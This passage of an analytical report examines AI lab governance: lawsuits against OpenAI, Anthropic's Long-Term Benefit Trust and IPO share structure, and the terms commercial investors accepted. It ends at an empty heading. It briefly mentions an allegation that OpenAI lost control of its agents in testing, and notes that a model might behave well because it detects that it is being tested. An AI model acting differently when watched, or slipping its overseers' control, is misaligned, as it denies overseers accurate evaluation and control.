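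The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If Attorney General Bonta can prove that OpenAI withheld details, its conduct would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 agreement, which promised his office timely information about its operations.

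Bonta's main legal grounds are California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which he could also use against a company not controlled by a charity, so the lawsuit alone is not evidence that nonprofit control works. The 2025 agreement gave him regular meetings with OpenAI and specific promises he could hold it to, but after the first serious accident he used powers he had before the agreement.

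### Musk's attempt to enforce a donor's expectations

The attorneys general won their conditions without having given OpenAI any money, while Elon Musk, who had given it about $38 million, won nothing. He sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he sought $150 billion. His main claims were that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donations for the purpose donors intended, and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

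On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal review of the case, explains that the verdict form required jurors to decide first, for each claim, whether the legal deadline for suing had passed. If it had, they were to stop there, so they never decided whether OpenAI had breached a trust or enriched itself unjustly. The jury's findings were not binding, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted them two days later.

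OpenAI therefore won the case without any finding on whether its conversion into a profit-seeking business was proper, so Musk's supporters cannot claim that the evidence proved a betrayal. It remains an open question how far a charity funded by donations can turn itself into a business.

The case is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to hold a lab to its mission by donating to it. Musk had exceptional wealth and years of emails with the founders, and his gifts made up a large part of OpenAI's early budget. But he had no board seat after February 2018, and he relied on a general duty instead of a contract that spelled out what OpenAI had to do and when he could sue. A donor could ask for a gift agreement that requires the charity to repay the money if it gives up control of its business, and to notify the donor of any plan to do so, which would make the deadline for suing easier to meet.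 Some of OpenAI's later investors reportedly negotiated a similar right to take back their money if OpenAI did not remove nonprofit control in time.

Without such a contract, a donor's best course may be to persuade an attorney general. The letter Not For Private Gain did this at a small fraction of the cost of Musk's lawsuit, and the officials acted while OpenAI still needed their agreement. But the official decides what to ask for. Jennings and Bonta kept the charity in control and allowed OpenAI to remove the profit cap, and a donor who cared most about the cap could not have overruled them.

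Musk has said he intends to appeal. A party normally cannot appeal until the court has decided the whole case, and his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the trust and enrichment claims so that he could appeal at once. As of 10 August 2026, according to Mondaq, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of all claims without a final judgment. If the parties settle, no appeal court will consider whether OpenAI kept its promise to its donors.

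## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Musk had to ask a court to enforce the promises he believed OpenAI had made. Anthropic's founders wanted to protect their company's mission without relying on lawsuits, so they gave outside trustees the power to elect directors and to remove them if they neglected the mission. All seven founders had worked at OpenAI, and according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024), Dario Amodei wrote most of the charter that commits OpenAI to safe development. On paper, the trustees' power grew until late 2024, but they were slow to use it, and some of it was removed in the 2026 listing.

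### Whether the early investors asked for it

Anthropic wrote the Trust's forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its 2021 funding round. Tallinn and the other investors in that round therefore accepted a future limit on their power over the board, but the committee had no votes in the company's first two years because it was not due to elect a director until 2023.

Investment documents record the terms both sides agreed to but don't show who proposed them. Anthropic says it had been developing the Trust's structure since the company was founded, and its lawyers credit the founders. Neither account describes the negotiations with investors, so both might omit an investor who pressed for the Trust in private. The selection of the first trustees is better evidence that the founders took the lead. Anthropic's board chose them after a year-long search. Investors who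 had bargained for the Trust would probably have wanted a formal say in choosing its trustees.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a mission-driven funder, sat on Anthropic's board in its early years and had left by mid-2024. Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in the 2021 round. Muehlhauser's seat resembles Karnofsky's at OpenAI, but the agreements that would show who had the right to choose Muehlhauser are private, and the founders may simply have wanted him. If a funder had that right, it did not last. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, found that by October 2026 the Trust and two groups of shareholders elected all seven directors, with no seat reserved for a philanthropic funder.

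Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and funded work on AI risk, led Anthropic's 2022 funding round. Anthropic says it used the years before 2023 to improve the legal structure and consider candidates. Its account does not connect Bankman-Fried with any change to the committee.

### What the trustees could do under the 2023 design

Several lawyers worked on the final version. Besides Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic thanks Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors, who helped look for weaknesses in the final version. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser, spoke with the company while it was designing the trust. She told TheWrap, in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that stability was a key aim because the founders "don't want their company to fall apart".

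The Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can sue trustees who misuse their position. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can do this, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but members of the public cannot. This right lets them sue trustees who break the trust's rules, not give the trustees orders, but the company and its stockholders are the ones the Trust is supposed to check.

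The trustees' main power comes from the Class T share, which let them elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (AI Lab Watch, 2024) reports that the second seat was due in July 2024 and the third in November. Anthropic had promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It said it started gradually so that it could correct mistakes in an untried structure, and because young companies often work best with few people involved in their governance, while outsiders need more protection as a company's effects on society grow.

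Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office choose their successors. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they do not have to follow them. The short term lets trustees drop a colleague who neglects the job, but it also means that a trustee who wants to confront the company needs the others' support every year to be reappointed.

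The Trust gets advance notice of major actions. As loops describes the charter in force in late 2026, these include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees cannot veto such deals. To stop one, they would have to persuade their directors to oppose it, or replace those directors, before it closed.

Anthropic set up the Trust for extreme events and did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. The trustees could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect the models from theft by a hostile state, even if a rival got to market first.

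### The override in successive charters

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. Until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. Finally, a large enough majority of the stockholders can override the trustees and make a change without their consent. In 2023, Anthropic did not publish the majority required for this override.

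Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, objected to this in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Soon afterwards he obtained the company's charters from the State of Delaware. They showed that amending the clauses on the Trust required both a defined stockholder vote, called the Transfer Approval Threshold, and the support of at least 75% of the board.

According to Longterm Wiki, which cites the charter through an automated check, the stockholder threshold was 75% of the voting power until November 2025. A second route involved majorities of the founders' and preferred investors' stock. Non-voting preferred shares and the Trust's own shares did not count.

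The requirement for 75% board approval gave the Trust protection beyond the stockholder threshold. On a board of five, 75% meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of its appointees would have had to support weakening it. The Trust could have removed any who seemed likely to do so. But the requirement protected only the clauses in the charter, and Stein-Perlman thought most of the stockholders' power over the Trust would come from the Trust Agreement, which was not public.

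Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026, shortly before the listing. The new text gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. They could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any override must be in the Trust Agreement, which was still private in early October. A Voting Agreement and an Investors' Rights Agreement were also still private. The Trust appeared to be a party to the Voting Agreement, which could in principle bind it to appoint particular directors. The Investors' Rights Agreement probably gave the investors' director some additional powers. loops expected that the listing might force Anthropic to publish some of these documents.

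The company's stated purpose, which the Trust shares, also changed between versions of the charter. Willison (2026) found that in the 2021 version the company promised to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording better suits a trust concerned with catastrophe, because a company could improve culture and technology for years while taking a small risk of disaster.

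### How the trustees used their power

The first five trustees took office in 2023. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, another global health charity. Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supports projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members have long worried about AI. Paul Christiano, the only alignment researcher among the five, had founded the Alignment Research Center. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

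Two of the five trustees soon left, Matheny in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and by that summer the Trust had not replaced either. The Trust was also late in choosing its first director. The news site Vox had reported that it would choose one in autumn 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software executive, did not join the board until the following spring.

The Trust could have elected a majority of the board from November 2024. Instead it added directors one at a time, while the board grew from five seats to seven. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a businessman who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House, joined in early 2026. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had appointed Liddell, and loops worked it out by elimination. On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic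 announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

The trustees therefore took about seventeen months to appoint the board majority they were entitled to choose, though they still met the four-year deadline. They may have had trouble finding qualified people without conflicts of interest, or seen no urgency because they were content with the existing board. After Kreps resigned in May 2026, the Trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the record before the listing, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elected a majority.

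The vacancy mattered because the charter let the chief executive break tied votes, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over delaying a model that summer, with the three Trust appointees on one side, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat, but it was still empty on 7 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic filed publicly for its listing.

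By then Shah was the only one of the original trustees left. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, had also joined and left by then. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Shah said the Trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in competition between countries.

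### The shares Anthropic listed

Anthropic's stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. The company now has five classes of common stock, described on the cover of its registration statement.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote together | Yes |
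| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The Class F share separates the founders' voting power from their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings of Class A stock, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares. About 5% of the company went to Anthropic's charitable fund, which received 846.8 million shares of Class N. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders own about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing votes. New share sales cannot dilute it either.

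Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, which leaves the decision to outside investors rather than the Trust. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split three to three on a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes support it, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes.

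The listing also changed who chooses the board. Anthropic's registration statement says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a retelling of a CTV News story, the Trust elects three directors on its own and only nominates a seventh. Appointing or removing the seventh requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

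| Who chooses the director | Seats in September 2026 | Seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common or general shareholders | 2 | 3 |
| Preferred investors | 1 | 0 |

Founder LLC normally decides the general shareholders' vote, so the founders in effect gained a third seat and a say over a fourth. The Trust lost its power to choose a majority of the board alone. Investors lost their separate right to a seat, which Anthropic had created in 2023 to balance the Trust.

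The Trust probably agreed to this. Under Delaware law, a class of stock normally votes separately on charter changes that reduce its special rights, so Anthropic would have needed either the trustees' consent or the override. The trustees may have thought that sharing the choice of the seventh director would prevent a crisis like OpenAI's. They have not publicly explained what they got in return.

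The Trust's remaining power also helped the founders. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. According to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. She can therefore help decide who holds the board's deciding vote, although the Trust's role was meant to make the board independent of the founders.

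### If the Trust wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in the chief executive after a dispute about releasing a model, and all seven founders support him. The trustees cannot dismiss him directly. They first have to agree among themselves, and a simple majority would require three of the four trustees in office. They might also lack evidence, since the company can withhold some information and the chief executive's own staff would have to supply much of the rest.

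The three directors whom the Trust alone elects would then have to support the dismissal. They owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, not to the trustees, and could conclude in good faith that dismissing him would wreck the company. The Trust could then replace them, and the founders could not block the replacements, but it would have to find people willing to join the board during the dispute.

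That gives the Trust three votes. The three directors elected with the founders' 50.1% would presumably vote the other way, so the result depends on the seventh seat.

| Seventh director | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat empty | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| Sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| Sides with the Trust | 4 | 3 | The board dismisses him |

The founders can defeat the motion without an ally in the seventh seat if that seat stays empty, because the vote would then tie. The nominating committee can keep it empty by turning down every candidate the Trust proposes. The board could normally change the committee's membership, but that would take the same fourth vote the motion lacks.

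The result of a vote on the chief executive's job could also depend on who attended. If he stayed away, the Trust's directors could win by three to two, but Delaware's default rules do not require him to do so. Those rules do require a majority of the full board to be present for a valid meeting. If all three of the founders' directors stayed away and the seventh seat was empty, the remaining three directors would be too few to meet.

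If the seventh director sides with the Trust, the founders could try to overrule the Trust with the help of employees, who would vote through their Class E shares. Founder LLC's 50.1% would not be enough by itself, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and read the registration statement closely, concludes that the two groups together have this power. If they stripped the Trust of its power over directors, the founders could elect a friendlier board and bring the chief executive back.

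It is hard to predict how the employees would vote. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with Altman within days, and Anthropic's employees might be just as loyal to their founders. However, Mowshowitz notes that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity. The people with the most votes would therefore have less personal wealth at stake than OpenAI's staff had, and some of them probably joined because they worried about AI. They might support the trustees in a dispute about safety.

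The founders could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. They would have more to lose than Altman did, because the Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If only two or three of them left, the share would remain, and their departure could still do a lot of damage.

If every seat had been filled, the Trust's directors could have won the same dismissal vote by four to three under the September charter, and the Trust would not have needed anyone else's consent to appoint them. Anthropic had reassured people for years that such a dismissal was unlikely. After OpenAI's crisis, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even after it had appointed three of five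 directors. That was accurate about the trustees' direct powers, but it left out what the directors they appointed could do. When Hadfield was asked whether something like OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic, she said she thought it could.

### When the founders leave

The Class T share has no expiry date, but the Class F share lasts only as long as enough founders stay, and Class E ends with it. Class A shareholders would then decide the general elections without the founders' block of votes, and employees would no longer have a part in overruling the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

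The board would also change to staggered elections, with about a third of the directors standing each year for three-year terms, so a hostile buyer of Anthropic's shares could not replace all the ordinary directors at one meeting. Anthropic has planned for the loss of the Class T share. If the share passed to someone not bound by the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, though by then the new holder might be choosing most of the directors.

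In 2023 Anthropic justified the Trust by arguing that checks on the company should grow stronger as its technology affected society more. But under the listing terms, the Trust becomes strongest after most of the founders have gone, and Mowshowitz thinks that will happen well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he and the company are both right about the timing, the founders will hold their block of votes throughout the period they designed the Trust for.

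### Whether the Trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman originally argued that stockholders might be able to cancel the Trust whenever they disliked its actions. He pointed out that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could hold a large share of the votes. These investors might never need to use their votes, since trustees who feared an override might avoid provoking one. He also doubted Anthropic's reasons for secrecy. Publishing a percentage would have done the company very little harm, so he suspected that the details were embarrassing.

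Stein-Perlman's worry about Amazon and Google now looks weaker. Their Class N shares carry no general vote, and even the earlier threshold excluded non-voting preferred stock. Public investors cannot outvote Founder LLC either. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic warned these investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors harder. Stein-Perlman was partly reassured when he read the charters and found clauses consistent with an attempt to give the Trust some independence, but he still thought all his concerns stood in some form.

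The Trust's appointments also suggest that it has some power. By April 2026 it had put four people on the board, and three of them were still there at the time of the October filing. Hastings was the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell made up a board committee on safety and risk. Such directors can demand information and question a launch without a formal dispute. The founders cannot remove them without overruling the Trust, which is more protection than DeepMind's ethics board ever had against Google.

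But the Trust is weak against the founders, who have gained most of the power that outside investors lack. Its directors can block a decision that needs a board majority, unless the seventh director joins the founders' three. They can't dismiss the chief executive or order a halt to training without winning a fourth vote. This is a serious limit, because an executive continuing an existing plan may not need a new board decision.

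The designers' defence of the override still has some force, since trustees who choose their own successors could become complacent or fall under a government's influence. Founders and employees who understand the technology may be better at judging whether this has happened than shareholders who want a dividend. But they would also be the most likely to resent a Trust that was doing its job. A fairer design might have let them replace the trustees but required the new ones to be independent, so that the founders could not respond to an unwelcome decision by abolishing the trustees' role.

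A reader of Stein-Perlman's post distinguished a structure that is ineffective by design from one that is ineffective in practice. The Trust's design gave it real power from 2024 until the listing, but the trustees left part of that power unused. They are not known to have publicly opposed Anthropic's leaders on any decision. They may have had no reason to, or may have changed the leaders' plans privately, but no open dispute has shown how far they would go in opposing them.

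### Whether it is a safety body

Mowshowitz instead complains that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees and directors are experienced people who could spot a conflict of interest or a badly run audit, but none of those in office in October 2026 had made a career of studying how advanced AI might escape human control.

The change in expertise since 2023 is smaller than it first appears. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the original trustees, and two of the other four ran global health charities. Anthropic has always listed national security, public policy and social enterprise alongside AI safety as the expertise it wanted. Security specialists are relevant to several of the company's stated fears, including the theft of models and their use by authoritarian governments. Narasimhan also runs a company that must show regulators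 its products are safe before selling them.

That experience helps less with the hardest questions about AI. An AI model, unlike a drug, might behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. A director who does not know how researchers check for this could accept a reassuring report from the company's staff. Not every trustee has to be a researcher, because the Trust can request resources from Anthropic and could use them to pay for independent advice. The trustees would still need to know when to distrust that advice, and a single trustee like Christiano could help the others judge that.

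*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence safety mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the board must consult the trustees before changing that policy, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The board does not have to take their advice, so the value of consulting them depends on whether they can recognise when a change would weaken a safeguard and persuade the directors not to make it.

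## Which terms commercial investors accepted and which they refused

Investors bought more than $80 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, knowing that the founders could outvote them and that a trust with no stake in the profits would elect directors. If commercial investors were always willing to accept such terms, safety-minded funders did not need to pay for them. Since 2019, commercial investors have given up votes fairly easily, often because they had other ways to influence a lab. They have been much less willing to accept a limit on their earnings once the limit looked likely to cost them money.

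### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, four months after OpenAI introduced its profit cap. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers, later examined the contracts. According to its report, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft accepted a cap on its financial return and left the nonprofit in charge of the business. Under the 2023 contract, investors could vote only on matters that typically protect their money. Microsoft still invested another $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion.

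Microsoft, a large commercial investor, accepted both a cap and nonprofit control, but it got much more than a share of OpenAI's profits. The 2019 agreement gave it sole responsibility for commercialising new technology from the partnership. It later held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, alongside OpenAI's own rights, and for years was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. The cap limited Microsoft's return on its investment, but not what it earned by renting computers to OpenAI or adding OpenAI's models to its own software, so it had less to lose from a cap than a venture fund with only a financial claim.

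Microsoft had also obtained a right to the kind of board seat that Open Philanthropy got with its grant. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director of the nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement left the right out. The CMA does not explain why. A director would have owed duties to the charity, and Microsoft may have thought that regular contact with OpenAI's executives was more useful. Ten months after the 2023 agreement, the board dismissed Altman, and Microsoft learned of it less than an hour before the public announcement.

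The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft, even without a director on OpenAI's board, had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the CMA's published decision omits many details, so it is not clear that Microsoft stopped it. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described how Microsoft could put pressure on it.

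### Why Amazon and Google accepted shares without votes

Amazon and Google had even fewer formal rights at Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. In return, Amazon received notes, a form of debt, that could convert into non-voting shares. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google bought non-voting shares and notes convertible into more of them, and it had no right to a board seat.

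| Investor | Limits it accepted | Other sources of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | Capped return, no say over management | Exclusive computing supply until 2025, exclusive licence, regular contact with executives |
| Amazon, in Anthropic | Notes convertible only into non-voting shares | Main cloud supplier, sale of Anthropic's models, consultation rights |
| Google, in Anthropic | Non-voting shares, no board seat | Cloud supplier, sale of Anthropic's models, consultation rights |

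The consultation rights let Amazon and Google advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Google's rights date from a side letter first signed in October 2022, which the regulator learned about only in April 2024. UKTN (2024) reported that Amazon also had a right to be told first of a change of control at Anthropic. A company with $4 billion at stake would want to know if a competitor was about to buy the lab, and it did not need voting rights to find out.

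Merger control gave Amazon and Google a reason not to want votes in Anthropic. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal if the investor gains "material influence" over the other company's policy, even without a majority stake. Votes and board seats are two of the main things the CMA looks for. In the United States, buyers normally have to notify the authorities before a large purchase of voting shares, but not before buying shares that carry no vote for directors. Both companies compete with Anthropic in developing AI models, so they could expect regulators to take an interest.

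Google's terms helped it in the British inquiry. Google had no votes and no director, so the CMA examined whether its consultation rights or expertise might give it influence anyway. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and internal documents did not show Anthropic deferring to Google. Anthropic had also avoided depending on a single supplier. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

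In Amazon's case, the CMA never decided whether the company had material influence over Anthropic. It could review the deal only if Anthropic's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of a relevant UK market, and neither was true. The CMA would have had no power to review the deal even if Amazon had held ordinary shares, although Amazon could not have been sure of that in 2023.

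An investor that gives up votes may still face regulatory scrutiny. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019, mostly through money, computers and licences. Formal positions also attract regulators' attention. Microsoft gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023, the month the British inquiry opened, and gave it up the following July.

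None of the three decisions explains why the investors agreed to weak voting rights. Anthropic had its own reason to offer non-voting shares, which kept two powerful companies from joining a shareholder vote against the Trust. If the investors also wanted non-voting shares, they gave up little by accepting them, and their agreement is weak evidence of how they would have treated a term they disliked. It does show that by October 2022, when Google signed its first side letter, a large commercial company was willing to invest in Anthropic without demanding a say in choosing its directors.

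### Public benefit corporations without a safety-minded funder

Venture funds often gain nothing by avoiding votes, so their willingness to back public benefit corporations (PBCs) is better evidence that ordinary investors will accept a stated mission. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) uses data on all Delaware PBCs and finds that they raise venture funding at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Investors' social preferences explain part of the difference. Venture firms invest more in PBCs when the firms raise funds meant to have a social impact. They invest less after states adopt policies against environmental and social investing, which constrain some of the funds' own backers.

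This finding is hard to reconcile with a general refusal by investors to fund PBCs, but it doesn't show that becoming a PBC doubles a company's chances of raising money. Founders who choose the form may have better ideas or connections. The finding also concerns how often companies raise money, not what investors pay for the shares.

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) uses data on investment in public benefit corporations (PBCs) to conclude that the form is gaining acceptance but may be only a secondary factor in venture firms' decisions. It notes that some critics regard the form as a thin disguise for ordinary profit-seeking. Dorff and colleagues expected investment to stay concentrated in small, new companies for some time. A listing worth more than $1 trillion five years later was far outside that forecast.

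Investors also give up very little by backing a PBC, since they normally still elect the directors and can vote to turn it into an ordinary company. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue that a legal change making it easier to give up PBC status raises doubts about the form's value, particularly for listed companies. The studies therefore help explain why investors accepted Anthropic's PBC status, but not why they accepted the Trust.

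Inflection AI was one of two AI labs that became public benefit corporations without a philanthropic funder demanding it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started the company in that form in 2022 with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. The following year it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff and acquired some of Inflection's assets, so the company's legal form did not stop a commercial investor from taking most of what made it valuable.

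Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and dropped that status by May 2024, the month it announced a $6 billion funding round. There is no public evidence that investors asked for the change, though the timing suggests they might have. Anthropic raised far more while remaining a PBC. Musk controlled xAI and may have seen no use for the obligation. The case shows that a founder can easily withdraw a promise about conduct when nobody else has the power to stop him.

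### The conditions in OpenAI's later funding rounds

OpenAI's later investors insisted on changes. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, who received convertible interests that were meant to become ordinary equity later. Press reports at the time said the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

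SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, attached a stricter condition to a larger sum. In April 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including $10 billion that it planned to pass on to other investors. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. Commercial investors have rarely put a figure on their objection to a lab's structure.

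The deadlines gave OpenAI a strong incentive to finish quickly. It would have had trouble repaying the $6.6 billion if it had already spent the money, and losing $20 billion would have upset its plans for new data centres. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also knew the deadlines. This probably helped them win concessions, since OpenAI could not risk missing SoftBank's deadline because of a long court case.

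These conditions covered OpenAI's whole structure, so they are not direct evidence of whether the investors objected more to the cap or to the charity's control. Better evidence comes from what investors did after the October 2025 recapitalisation, which removed the cap but left the charity in control. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment that December, and investors put in another $122 billion the following March.

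The profit cap was the one term commercial investors would not accept. They would have preferred to end the charity's control as well, but they paid anyway when the attorneys general kept it. By then the control was also less threatening, because most of the Foundation's directors sat on the company's board too. Investors might have been less willing to accept an independent board like the one that dismissed Altman.

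The amount of money OpenAI needed also matters. A lab raising $1 billion can choose a few partners with unusual motives, as OpenAI did in 2019, but one raising $40 billion needs investors who answer to their own lenders and shareholders. The CMA reports that OpenAI gave this reason for its restructuring, saying it wanted to raise further capital on "more conventional terms". Anthropic's case suggests that the problem was mostly the cap on investors' returns, because Anthropic never had one and later raised even larger sums with its Trust in place.

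### The artificial general intelligence clause

Microsoft also accepted limits on its rights to AGI in its contracts with OpenAI. According to the CMA, Microsoft's exclusive licence did not cover certain technology, including AGI, to which OpenAI kept exclusive rights. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to declare when AGI had arrived. In principle, these terms kept the most dangerous and valuable system out of the hands of a company with a duty to its shareholders.

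Microsoft gave up little by agreeing to this term in 2019, because few people expected AGI within the life of the contract. As the models improved, the risk grew that OpenAI would declare an end to Microsoft's rights. OpenAI's board might have had a safety reason for doing so, but OpenAI also had a large financial reason, and an outsider would have had trouble telling which one motivated the decision.

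Microsoft had apparently protected itself to some extent. In December 2024 The Information reported that it and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI in terms of systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. The charity had promised to keep AGI away from commercial owners because of its capabilities, but this definition made the promise depend on profits instead. A highly dangerous system without a profitable use might not have counted as AGI.

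OpenAI and Microsoft revised their AGI clause as part of OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalisation, which left Microsoft with about 27% of the company. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods last until the panel confirms AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft may also pursue AGI by itself or with other companies.

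If OpenAI declared AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have had no right to the new system under the original contract. Under the revised one, Microsoft could use the system for another four years even if the panel confirmed the declaration, and would lose access only to the research methods behind it. The panel is an improvement because OpenAI no longer judges a question on which it stands to gain, but the revision removed most of the protection the clause was supposed to provide.

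Commercial investors accepted both the AGI clause and the profit cap when the event that would trigger each seemed remote, and renegotiated both as it came closer. A safety-minded funder should therefore not rely much on an investor's agreement to a term that will not affect the investor for ten years.

### The price of Anthropic's shares

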